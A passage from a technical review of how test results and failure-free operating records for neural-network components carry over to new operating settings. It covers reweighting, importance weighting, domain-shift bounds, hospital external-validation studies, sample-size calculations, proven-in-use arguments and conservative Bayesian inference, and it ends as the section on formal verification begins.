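The other half of the assumption is that test and operational inputs follow the same distribution. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, point out that developers can break this assumption by adding hand-picked difficult cases to the training data. Adding difficult cases to a verification set causes a similar problem, because the raw error rate on that set no longer estimates the rate in service. *Concepts of Design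 Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the avionics company Daedalean, states that any performance guarantee requires the inputs in use to match the distribution identified during development. More data from the old setting cannot replace this match. Testing on a million road signs would tell the firm the miss rate on the road to within about 0.04 percentage points, but nothing more about the miss rate in the yard.

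### Reweighting by condition

If the two settings differ only in how often each condition occurs, the firm can correct the result with the formula for the overall failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 1% of signs in clear air and 12% in fog. On a road where 10% of signs are in fog, it misses 2.1% of all signs. In a yard where 40% are in fog, the forecast miss rate is 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 12% = 5.4%. To make this forecast, the firm needs weather records from the yard but no labelled images.

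In *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks*, O'Brien, Goble and colleagues (2019) tested the method on a network that controls a simulated robot. The robot has to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting an obstacle that crosses its path. Three numbers describe each scenario: the obstacle's speed, its starting time and the distance to the goal. In 100,000 tests spread evenly over all the possibilities, the robot succeeded in 90.35%, failed harmlessly in 4.18% and collided with the obstacle in 5.47%. The researchers divided the scenarios into 1,000 cells, ten steps for each number, and recorded the results in each cell. They then reweighted the cells to forecast performance under four new operating profiles. All the forecasts were within 2% of the results from another 100,000 simulations of each profile.

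They forecast harmless and harmful failures separately, which matters for safety because the two kinds occurred under different conditions. The harmless failures occurred when obstacle speed was at most 0.80 inches per second, and the collisions occurred when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. A new input distribution could therefore increase the number of collisions while lowering the overall error rate.

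The forecasts were less accurate for profiles that followed a bell curve. Two of these had obstacle speeds centred on 3 inches per second, with negative values set to zero, so the obstacle never moved in about 7% of runs. In the original tests, speeds in the slowest cell were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average for that cell therefore came from a different mix of scenarios, which probably explains part of the error. O'Brien and colleagues recommend smaller cells, but there are soon too many to fill. With six numbers per scenario instead of three, dividing each into ten steps would make a million cells, and 100,000 tests would leave at least nine-tenths of them empty.

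A camera system also lacks some of the simulation's advantages. In the simulation, the three numbers cover everything outside the network that affects the outcome, and each cell contains at least one test. O'Brien and colleagues mention a network tested in Palo Alto and used in Seattle, where weather records would supply the frequencies, but they leave such cases to future work. Countless images fit the description "rain", so reweighting gives the right answer for Seattle only if the network's error rate in rain is the same in both cities.

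The forecast can fail because the locomotive's camera sits higher than the car's, so the boards appear at an unfamiliar angle. Suppose this raises the miss rate to 3% in clear air and 25% in fog. The detector then misses 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 25% = 11.8% of boards, more than twice the forecast of 5.4%. Neither the road data nor the weather records would reveal the error. Adding camera height to the list of conditions would not help, because the road test includes only one height.

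### Importance weighting and the effective sample size

Importance weighting applies the same correction to single inputs instead of broad conditions. Each test example x gets a weight:

w(x) = probability of x in the new setting / probability of x in the old setting

The estimated error rate in the new setting is then the average of weight × error over the test examples, where error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The estimate is valid if each input has the same correct answer in both settings and every input that can occur in the new setting could also occur in the old one.

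Large weights make the estimate less certain, because a few examples then determine most of it. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Suppose 100 of the firm's 1,000 test signs stood in fog. For a yard with 40% fog, each foggy sign gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4 and each clear one a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. The weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,000, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500. This figure overstates the precision of the 5.4% forecast, because most of the misses occurred in fog, where the weights are largest. The forecast is about as uncertain as one from 300 signs drawn at random in the yard. If only 10 of the 1,000 signs had stood in fog, the effective sample size would be 61.

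Nobody knows the probability of a particular image, so engineers usually estimate the weights by training a second network to distinguish old images from new ones. If this network is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a road image an 80% chance of coming from the yard, its weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. But when the network can distinguish the two settings almost perfectly, nearly every road image gets a weight close to zero and the estimate depends on a few unusual ones.

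### Inputs the old setting never had

If the road test included no fog, calculating the weight for fog would require dividing by zero. In practice, the calculation runs without warning because there is no foggy example to weight. The 1,000 clear-weather signs each get a weight of 0.6, and the estimated miss rate is 0.6%, as if the detector found every sign in fog. Some versions of the method divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of examples, which gives 1%, as if fog had no effect on the miss rate.

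Engineers therefore need a separate check that the old data cover the new conditions. Kaindl and Kramer suggest borrowing the applicability domain from chemical risk assessment, where a model may interpolate between known cases but not extrapolate beyond them. The error rates would apply only inside this domain. They compare this restriction with hardware, whose probability of failure depends on temperature.

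Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, describe a way to draw such a boundary. They treat each recorded operating condition as an anchor point, surrounded by a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. If αᵢ(x) is the value of the i-th function at a new condition x, the overall affinity is:

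affinity(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

A condition counts as inside the domain if its affinity reaches a threshold set with held-out data. Suppose a road record has anchor points at visibilities of 200 and 300 metres, each with a width of 50 metres. A visibility of 250 metres then has an affinity of 0.85, while one of 50 metres has 0.01.

Repeated visits to the same condition do not change the boundary, so the method can show whether the old data included a condition like the new one, but the frequencies for reweighting have to come from another source. The method also uses only recorded quantities, such as visibility or speed, so it would miss brake dust on the boards unless someone had recorded it.

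### A bound on the error in a new setting

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived an upper limit that does not assume a fixed relation between inputs and correct answers. For a network h that sorts inputs into two classes:

error in the new setting ≤ error in the old setting + ½d + λ

- The error in the old setting is what the original test estimates.
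- The distance d measures how differently the two sets of inputs affect networks of the same design as h. For any pair of such networks, one can compare how often they disagree on old inputs and how often on new ones. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce.
- The term λ (lambda) is the smallest combined error, old plus new, that any single network of this design could achieve.

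Suppose the detector's old error is 2%, and some pair of networks disagrees on 3% of road images but 18% of yard images. Then ½d is at least 15 percentage points. Even if λ were only 1%, the limit would be at least 18%. Because the limit allows for the worst case, it can be well above the detector's actual error in the yard, which might be 4%.

Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled images, since they only need to count disagreements, but finding the worst pair is difficult. Deep networks are also flexible enough to separate almost any two collections of images, which pushes ½d towards 1 and the limit above 100%. Kaindl and Kramer found a similar problem with related bounds that predict test error from training error. The values were wrong by orders of magnitude, though sorting networks by these values gave roughly the right order.

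Estimating λ requires labels from the new setting, because λ includes the error there. Suppose two yards produce identical images, so d is zero, and 20% of the images show a red-and-white board that means "stop" in one yard and "proceed" in the other. Any network that reads the board correctly in one yard misreads it in the other, so its combined error is at least 20%. No number of unlabelled images could reveal this. The methods in the previous section that forecast accuracy without labels have to assume, in some form, that such changes of meaning are small.

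### Evidence from hospitals

Medical imaging has the largest body of evidence on how test results carry over, because many groups have tested a network both at the hospital that supplied its training data and at another hospital. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used chest X-rays from three sources: 112,120 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital and 3,807 from an Indiana hospital network. They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The table gives each network's AUROC on held-out images, which measures how often the network ranks an X-ray with pneumonia above one without.

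| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | Both tests pooled | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each single-source network did worse at the other large hospital (p < 0.001). The networks also scored lower at Indiana, but the drops were not statistically significant. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, and the 95% intervals extend about 0.08 on either side, so the data are also compatible with a large drop.

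The pooled score of 0.931 is misleading. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861. The network could use this difference, since another network of the same kind recognised the hospital from the image in more than 99.9% of cases at each hospital. Joint training brought almost no benefit when each hospital was scored separately.

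Zech and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial training sets of 20,000 patients, varying only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. The network trained with equal rates at both hospitals scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 at Indiana. The network trained with nearly all the cases from Mount Sinai scored 0.899 on the pooled test and 0.641 at Indiana, so a developer who looked only at the pooled test would have chosen the network that did worse at Indiana.

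Importance weighting on whole images would also work poorly between these hospitals, because a network can distinguish their images almost perfectly. Reweighting by disease rate works better. With a threshold that caught 95% of pneumonia cases, the Mount Sinai network raised false alarms for 57% of patients without pneumonia at Mount Sinai, and 48% of all its alarms were correct. If those error rates held at the NIH, where pneumonia is much rarer, about 2% of alarms would be correct; the actual figure was 1.4%. Reweighting accounted for most of the fall, but not for the rise in false alarms to 82.5% of patients without pneumonia. Zech and colleagues also reset the threshold using labels from each hospital, so a hospital without labels could not have counted on catching 95% of cases.

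Different labelling may account for some of the decline. Mount Sinai counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the other two sources were stricter. If two hospitals would label the same image differently, λ is above zero however good the network is.

Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies of 86 algorithms, published between 2015 and April 2021. Performance fell at the outside site for 70 of the algorithms (81%). The fall was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 algorithms, and at least 0.10 for 21. No study characteristic was associated with the size of the fall, so a buyer could not use these characteristics to predict how far an algorithm's performance would fall. The studies measured performance in different ways, and the outside data sets were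 usually smaller. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022), another review, found an average fall of 6% in 77 studies, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss.

More recent work has found the same variation. In *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025) report a median fall in AUROC of about 0.03 for CT and MRI systems. This median deserves little weight, because their review covers only six studies and contains errors (one table lists a study of the nasopharynx under prostate cancer). *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) gives firmer evidence of small losses from a larger experiment. It tested five network configurations, trained on one large collection of chest X-rays, on two other collections of more than 25,000 images each. AUROC fell by only 0.9 to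 2.7 percentage points.

A high AUROC at the new site does not guarantee usable decisions, because AUROC measures how well the network ranks cases and does not depend on the threshold at which it raises an alarm. In *A Resource-Efficient Hybrid Deep Learning Framework with External Validation for Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2026), a network for detecting bleeding in the brain had an AUROC of 0.960 on scans from an Iraqi hospital, but at its default threshold it found only 77.4% of the positive scan slices. *NeuroPlast* (2026) reports a network that instead raised too many false alarms. It was trained on children's chest X-rays from Guangzhou and tested on images from Qatar and Bangladesh, where it had an AUROC of 0.949 and detected 99.4% of pneumonia cases but correctly cleared only 59.4% of the normal X-rays. Its overall accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%. A hospital with some labelled local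 images could correct much of this by adjusting the threshold.

Some networks would have needed more than a new threshold. *NeuroPlast* also includes a skin-image classifier trained in Vienna, which detected 45.2% of melanomas in its own data and 18.6% in images from Barcelona. A review of how aortic tears are diagnosed, *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (2026), describes a network whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital. Further training on local data raised it only to 0.74.

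Results can also change within a single hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two sets of chest X-rays from one institution, gathered over different but overlapping periods. Its AUROC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

Occasionally a network performs better on data from outside its original setting. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of work on an eye cancer, describes a network whose AUROC rose from 0.864 to 0.931 at the Mayo Clinic, possibly because the disease progressed at a different rate among the patients there. Yu and colleagues advise caution with such gains, which can arise when training images leak into the outside test set or when the outside patients are unrepresentative.

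An average over many sites is a poor forecast for the next one. *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a meta-analysis not limited to imaging, found that models detected 90% of lupus cases on average in nine studies with outside data, barely less than the 92% in studies without it. But the 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from 32% to 99%. To find out where in that range a network would fall, a hospital has to test it on its own patients.

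### How many local labels a check needs

Suppose the firm must show, with 95% confidence, that its detector misses fewer than 5% of boards in the yard. The smallest test that can show this allows no misses. A detector with a true miss rate of 5% would find n boards in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. The firm can therefore label 59 randomly chosen boards and accept the detector if it finds them all.

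This test often rejects good detectors. One that misses only 2% of boards has about a 30% chance (0.98⁵⁹) of passing. A larger test can allow some misses and still give the same protection against a bad detector, as a one-sided Clopper-Pearson calculation shows.

| Boards tested | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 2% | Chance of passing if it is 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 9% |
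| 93 | 1 | 44% | 11% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 15% |
| 336 | 10 | 92% | 21% |

If the firm expects a true miss rate of about 2%, testing 336 boards is reasonable. Hoeffding's inequality, with a margin of 3 percentage points and δ = 5%, would require 2,050 boards. If the detector's miss rate is only slightly below the limit, 336 boards are too few.

The firm has to choose the number of boards and the permitted number of misses before it starts, because adding boards until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence. The boards must come from separate, randomly chosen encounters across the yard's usual weather and hours, because 336 frames of one board count as little more than a single example. To make a separate claim about fog, the firm needs 336 boards seen in fog. If it uses some local images to retrain the detector or move its threshold, it has to test on different images.

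When testing how often a network misses a disease, only patients who have the disease count toward the sample size. At Indiana's pneumonia rate of 1%, a hospital would have to collect about 5,800 X-rays to obtain 59 positive ones, compared with about 170 at Mount Sinai's rate. Indiana's 39 cases were too few for this target. Even if a network had detected all 39, the test could have shown only that it misses fewer than 7.4% of cases.

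The minimum number of test examples is inversely proportional to the permitted error rate. A limit of 1 miss in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent local examples with no misses. For much rarer failures, developers usually use operating records instead.

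## Reusing failure-free operation as evidence in a new setting

An operating record can cover far more encounters than a labelled test, and a safe system's record contains few or no failures. A record without failures sets an upper limit on the failure probability but does not show that it is zero.

### The zero-failure bound

The test of 59 boards without a miss is one case of a general bound. To claim with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is below p, a firm needs n independent trials without a failure, where n is large enough that:

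(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. For p = 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 trials, or about 3,000. One failure in the record raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials.

Suppose the locomotive passes 20 boards a day. It needs 150 days to collect 3,000 encounters, and 41 years to collect the 300,000 that a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 would require. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass 20 stop signs a day collects 300,000 encounters in a day and a half. The firm would obviously like to use the cars' record for the locomotive. (Even on the road, the true number of independent trials is smaller, since a commuter passes the same signs every morning.)

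### Proven-in-use arguments

Several safety standards allow a proven-in-use argument, which uses a component's long service elsewhere as evidence that it is safe. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) say the argument is typically used when a product moves to a different environment, or to a job with a higher integrity level than its makers intended. For the lowest integrity level in IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, they cite a requirement of 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This is the failure-free time needed to support a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours.

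The limits for cars are much stricter. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the observed incident rate must stay below 1,000 per billion hours at the lowest of the four integrity levels and below 1 per billion hours at the highest. Showing with 95% confidence that a network meets the strictest limit takes 3 billion hours without an incident. A million cars driven for 400 hours a year would take seven and a half years to accumulate those hours, and few developers would leave a network unchanged for that long.

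Schäbe and Braband argue that failure statistics can apply to software because its surroundings trigger its faults at random. The faults themselves don't change, and the software always gives the same output for the same inputs and internal state. If the faults are rare, independent of each other, and exposed to a steady mix of inputs, failures arrive at a constant average rate, as in a Poisson process. The same reasoning applies to a network with frozen weights.

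It also shows that the argument requires the old environment to be typical of the new one, the component to stay the same, and the operator to record every failure and all time in use. Schäbe and Braband say that a component with a corrected bug usually counts as a different component. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies this to networks by requiring the program file and the processor to be identical to those in the record. A developer who relies on proven-in-use evidence therefore can't readily improve the network by retraining it.

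A component's good record on the Ariane 4 rocket did not carry over to Ariane 5. Engineers reused the inertial reference platform of Ariane 4 and cut back on testing because of that record. Ariane 5 had a greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a number that the software could not convert, and the computers on both the main and the backup platform crashed during the first flight in 1996. Schäbe and Braband credit the component with 116 faultless missions, a figure that includes launches after 1996. Even that record would support only the claim that the failure probability is below about 2.5% per mission, and only for flight paths like those of Ariane 4.

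The recording requirement is hard to meet because failures can go unnoticed in the record. If a human driver stops at a sign that the detector missed, the record may well show nothing wrong at the junction. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, discuss a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. When the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the outcome does not show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad also find that logs which record a failure but not its type (a missed hazard or a false alarm) can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

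### A failure-free record under a different mix of conditions

Reweighting by condition requires a failure rate for each condition, but a record without failures gives only upper limits. A cruder rule still works if the failure rate within each condition stays the same. If no condition is more than k times as common in the new setting as in the old one, the overall failure rate is at most k times as high. Suppose fog accounts for 10% of encounters on the road and 40% in the yard, so k = 4. The 3,000 failure-free encounters that support a limit of 0.001 on the road support a limit of 0.004 in the yard. To claim 0.001 in the yard, the firm needs 12,000 failure-free encounters on the road.

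The rule fails if the new setting contains a condition that the old one lacked, because k is then infinite. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, deal with such inputs by assuming the worst. In their example, a stop-sign detector tested on German roads may miss at most 2 signs in 1,000 without giving a warning. They suppose that 5 signs in 10,000 fall outside the tested scope, for instance because the car has crossed into France, and count every one of these as a miss. The limit for signs within the scope is therefore:

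(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

At 95% confidence, this raises the required number of failure-free trials from about 1,500 to about 2,000. If more than 2 signs in 1,000 lay outside the scope, no amount of testing within it could show that the target was met, and the proportion in a yard full of shunting boards is far higher than that.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

The zero-failure bound uses only the record, but an assessor usually knows more, such as how carefully the developers designed and tested the system. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with the record. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which weights each possible failure probability by how likely they believe it is. They multiply each weight by the chance of seeing the record if that failure probability were the true one, then rescale the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution.

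The weak point is the prior. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, warn that even a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability as equally likely, adds assumptions that nobody has justified and can make the conclusion dangerously optimistic. They recommend conservative Bayesian inference, which does not choose a single prior:

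1. State the claim, for example that the failure probability is at most 0.001.
2. State only those beliefs that the evidence can support, for example 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.0001.
3. Consider every prior distribution that agrees with these beliefs.
4. Update each of them with the record, and report the lowest confidence in the claim that any of them gives.

In this example the worst prior is easy to find. It puts the 80% at exactly 0.0001, the highest value allowed, because successes favour that value least. It puts the other 20% just above 0.001, where the claim is false but successes do the least to discredit it. If θ is the 80%, ε is 0.0001, t is the threshold of 0.001 and n is the number of failure-free trials, then:

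confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − t)ⁿ]

The confidence is 0.827 after 200 trials and reaches 0.95 after about 1,730, compared with 2,995 for the zero-failure bound. This reduction depends entirely on the 80%. An assessor who could justify only 10% would have a confidence of 0.62 after 3,000 trials, whereas a uniform prior would give 0.95 after the same number of trials.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that the worst prior is a cautious interpretation of the evidence that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs but need not be what the assessor thinks. Nobody therefore has to believe that the failure probability is either exactly 0.0001 or just above 0.001.

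Zhao and colleagues list other beliefs that can serve as constraints, such as an upper limit on the average failure probability or some confidence that the system is perfect. Confidence in perfection can be reasonable for a small conventional program. For a network, they suggest confidence that training has reached the lowest error the task allows, which is above zero if people disagree about the correct labels. They admit that turning the quality of data collection or training into a confidence level like 80% is an unsolved problem and probably requires expert judgement.

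The theorems used to justify reusing failure-free operation as evidence assume that trials are independent and that the operating profile doesn't change. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) relaxes the first assumption by letting assessors state how strongly they suspect that trials are correlated. Moving to a new setting changes the operating profile, which violates the second assumption.

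### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues extend the method to their example of a vehicle that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and suppose that it had no failures in winter. They treat the failure probabilities per scenario, X_A in winter and X_B in summer, as two unknowns with a joint prior, and set three constraints:

- The assessor is 80% confident that X_A ≤ 0.0001.
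- The assessor is 80% confident that X_B ≤ 0.0001.
- The assessor is 90% confident that X_B ≤ X_A.

In their notation, ε = 0.0001, θ = 0.8 and φ = 0.9. The third constraint is the assumption that the new context is "no worse than the existing system", and it connects the winter record to the summer claim. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar principle in a French railway law, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. American medical-device rules have a similar requirement, called substantial equivalence. But under those rules a manufacturer has to demonstrate equivalence, while here the assessor assumes it, with 90% confidence, before any summer driving.

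The 90% is based on adverse scenarios making up a smaller share of summer scenarios (9%) than of winter ones (14%). No calculation leads from these shares to 90%. If all failures happened in adverse scenarios, and summer's adverse scenarios were at least 1.6 times as likely as winter's to cause a failure, the network would fail more often in summer. This might be the case if the network handled low sun worse than rain.

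Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report a confidence of 0.844 that X_B ≤ 0.001 after 200 failure-free summer scenarios with no winter evidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises the confidence to about 0.899. They conclude that 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and that the benefit levels off as the number of winter scenarios grows. They describe the confidence as a guaranteed lower bound over all priors that satisfy the constraints, but omit the proof for brevity.

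### Recalculating the worst case

A lower bound over all permitted priors cannot exceed the confidence given by any one of them, so a single permitted prior is enough to test the guarantee. The prior below divides belief between four possibilities. Each weight is the initial belief in a possibility multiplied by the chance of the observed successes under it. Both cases use 200 summer scenarios.

| Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer | Initial belief | Weight after 1,000 winter scenarios | Weight after 10,000 winter scenarios |
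|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.7 | 0.621 | 0.252 |
| 0 | just above 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| just above 0.001 | the same as in winter | 0.1 | 0.030 | under 0.001 |

This prior satisfies every printed constraint. It assigns probability 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 to a winter failure probability of at most 0.0001, and the same to a summer failure probability of at most 0.0001. Summer is worse than winter only if the vehicle is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer, which has probability 0.1, so the "no worse" assumption holds with probability 0.9.

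With 1,000 winter scenarios, the confidence that the summer claim is true is 0.621 / (0.621 + 0.082 + 0.030) = 0.847, below the reported 0.899. With 10,000, it is 0.252 / (0.252 + 0.082) = 0.755, less than the 80% confidence the assessor had in a stricter limit before seeing any evidence.

The reported numbers are therefore not lower bounds under the printed constraints. Even the starting figure of 0.844 is too high, because with no winter evidence the method reduces to the single-setting formula above, which gives 0.827. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues may have used a further constraint that they did not print, but readers cannot check this without the proof.

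More old evidence does not always help, either. The last column of the next table shows the effect of also assuming that the winter failure probability is never below 0.0001.

| Failure-free winter scenarios | Reported confidence | Recalculated worst case | Worst case with the extra assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 | 0.827 | 0.827 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.847 | 0.856 |
| 2,200 | not given | 0.858 | 0.880 |
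| 10,000 | not given | 0.755 | 0.893 |

Under the printed constraints, the worst case peaks near 2,200 winter scenarios and then falls towards zero. As failure-free winter scenarios accumulate, probability gradually shifts towards a vehicle that is perfect in winter, which in this prior is inadequate in summer. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes a similar reversal in a single setting, where an assessor who starts with weak evidence can grow more doubtful with every success.

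Winter scenarios therefore don't replace summer ones at a fixed rate. In the recalculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 160 summer ones (somewhat more than the reported 120) and 2,200 replace about 260, but using 10,000 does harm.

A network can quite plausibly rely on a feature that causes no trouble until glare or dense foliage appears. This is a less extreme case than a vehicle that never fails in winter, which an assessor might dismiss as far-fetched. No winter record, however long, can rule it out. The extra assumption prevents the reversal, and Salako and Muhammad likewise set practical lower limits on error probabilities in their analysis. But an assessor has to defend the assumption like any other belief, and even with it the confidence levels off at 0.893, still below the figure reported for 1,000 scenarios.

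The method is of little use for the railway yard in its present form. The yard has more fog and night work than the road, so 90% confidence that it is no worse would be hard to defend. The firm also has to retrain its detector on yard boards, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system for future work. Salako and Muhammad mention earlier results for vehicles whose software has changed, but these too depend on an assumption of improvement or on prior confidence that the software has no faults.

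### A failure rate for each small region of input

A single failure probability for a whole season doesn't show the conditions in which failures occur. Dong and colleagues instead divide the possible inputs into very small cells. As O'Brien and colleagues did with the robot's scenarios, they weight each cell's error rate by the cell's share of the inputs, which they estimate from collected data. They estimate the error rate by testing the network on random inputs generated within each cell. The cells are small enough that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. This relies on an observation that, in real image collections, images of different classes differ by at least some minimum distance.

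Cells without data have no labelled inputs, so Dong and colleagues treat the label that the network gives most often there as correct. If the network is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method counts it as right. Their simplest experiment divides a square of two-dimensional points into 62,500 cells. The estimated error rate is 0.49%, but the network mislabelled 1.8% of the points in a held-out test, and this bias may explain part of the gap. The bias would probably be larger in a new application, where most of the relevant cells would be empty.

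The stated precision is also doubtful. Dong and colleagues give an upper confidence bound of 0.4899% for this experiment, barely above the estimate, but their formula gives about 0.9% with the variance they report, 0.000004. Either the column of variances contains standard deviations, or they added a multiple of the variance where the formula requires a multiple of its square root.

Photographs have too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress the images into a few features, estimate the operating profile over those features, and test only a sample of cells.

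### CUBICS: a separate estimate for each operating condition

For each operating condition, such as rain at night, *CUBICS* keeps a count of successes and failures, which can come from tests or from shadow mode, in which the network runs in a vehicle without controlling it. With r successes and s failures, the estimate for a condition is:

expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

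The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of 50%, which affects the estimate less as data accumulate. With no data, the uncertainty is 1. The overall estimate is again weighted by frequency, and it also accounts for uncertainty in the frequencies.

The researchers tested the method on YOLOv12, an object detector, with BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They trained the detector on the training images, sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in those validation images the detector found. The pooled estimate combines the results from all weather conditions and times of day.

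| Condition | People found | People missed | Expected success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled estimate looks very precise but does not show the poor result in fog. Only 22 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk, but an ordinary 95% interval for the success rate in that condition runs from about 8% to 45%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the poor result. Several of the 22 may appear in the same image, which would widen the interval. The researchers list this condition among those where performance looks adequate but more data is needed, but performance does not look adequate when the detector misses three people in four.

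Combining the separate estimates according to the frequencies in the data set again gave an expected success rate of 0.653, but with about 21 times the uncertainty. The combined figure is therefore more cautious than the pooled one, but no more accurate for the same mix of conditions. The separate estimates are more useful for transfer because an operator can weight them to match a new site. At a site where half the people appear in clear daylight and half in fog at dawn or dusk, the forecast success rate would be 0.45.

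The method depends on knowing which condition each observation belongs to. To test the effect of mistakes, the researchers moved up to 50% of the clear-daytime results into other conditions. The estimates became more optimistic and harder to tell apart, particularly where data were scarce, but the ranking of conditions by risk stayed the same. They also say that the uncertainty rises, so such mistakes do not produce false confidence.

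Their formulas contradict this for the condition that receives the wrong data. Moving 1% of the clear-daytime results into fog at dawn or dusk adds about 28 successes and 15 failures to the original 5 and 17. The expected success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.51, while the uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. An engineer would therefore overestimate both the detector's performance in that condition and the strength of the evidence for it.

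The same error can arise even when no image is mislabelled. When the condition is uncertain, CUBICS divides each observation between the possible conditions according to their probability. A weather sensor that assigns every clear daytime image a 1% probability of being fog at dawn would shift the estimate by exactly this amount. Rare conditions are the most affected, because a small fraction of the observations from a common condition can outnumber all the real observations of a rare one. An operator could guard against this by counting an observation towards a rare and dangerous condition only when the sensor is nearly certain.

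The starting assumption has much less influence. Changing it from 10% to 90% raised the estimate for fog at dawn or dusk from 0.22 to 0.28 and left the estimate for clear daytime almost unchanged. However, old observations never lose weight, so the estimates can remain too favourable long after the network's performance starts to decline.

A firm that brings a network to a new site can collect the missing evidence in shadow mode or through a staged deployment. Salako and Muhammad describe work that limits a vehicle's early operation and uses each failure-free stage to justify a slightly longer one. Rare conditions take the longest to cover. If fog accounts for 1% of encounters, the firm needs about 300,000 encounters to collect 3,000 in fog.

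## Formal verification, robustness tests and coverage measures on different kinds of input

Formal verification proves a claim about a network for every input in a set, including inputs that nobody has recorded, so engineers can sometimes check how the network behaves in a rare condition before that condition occurs. They have to describe the set exactly, which is easy for some kinds of input and has so far been impossible for others.

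### How a solver checks a network

A verification query consists of a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition that its outputs must then satisfy. A program called a solver tries either to prove that the output condition holds for every permitted input or to find a counterexample, meaning a permitted input that violates it. The solver may also run out of time before doing either.

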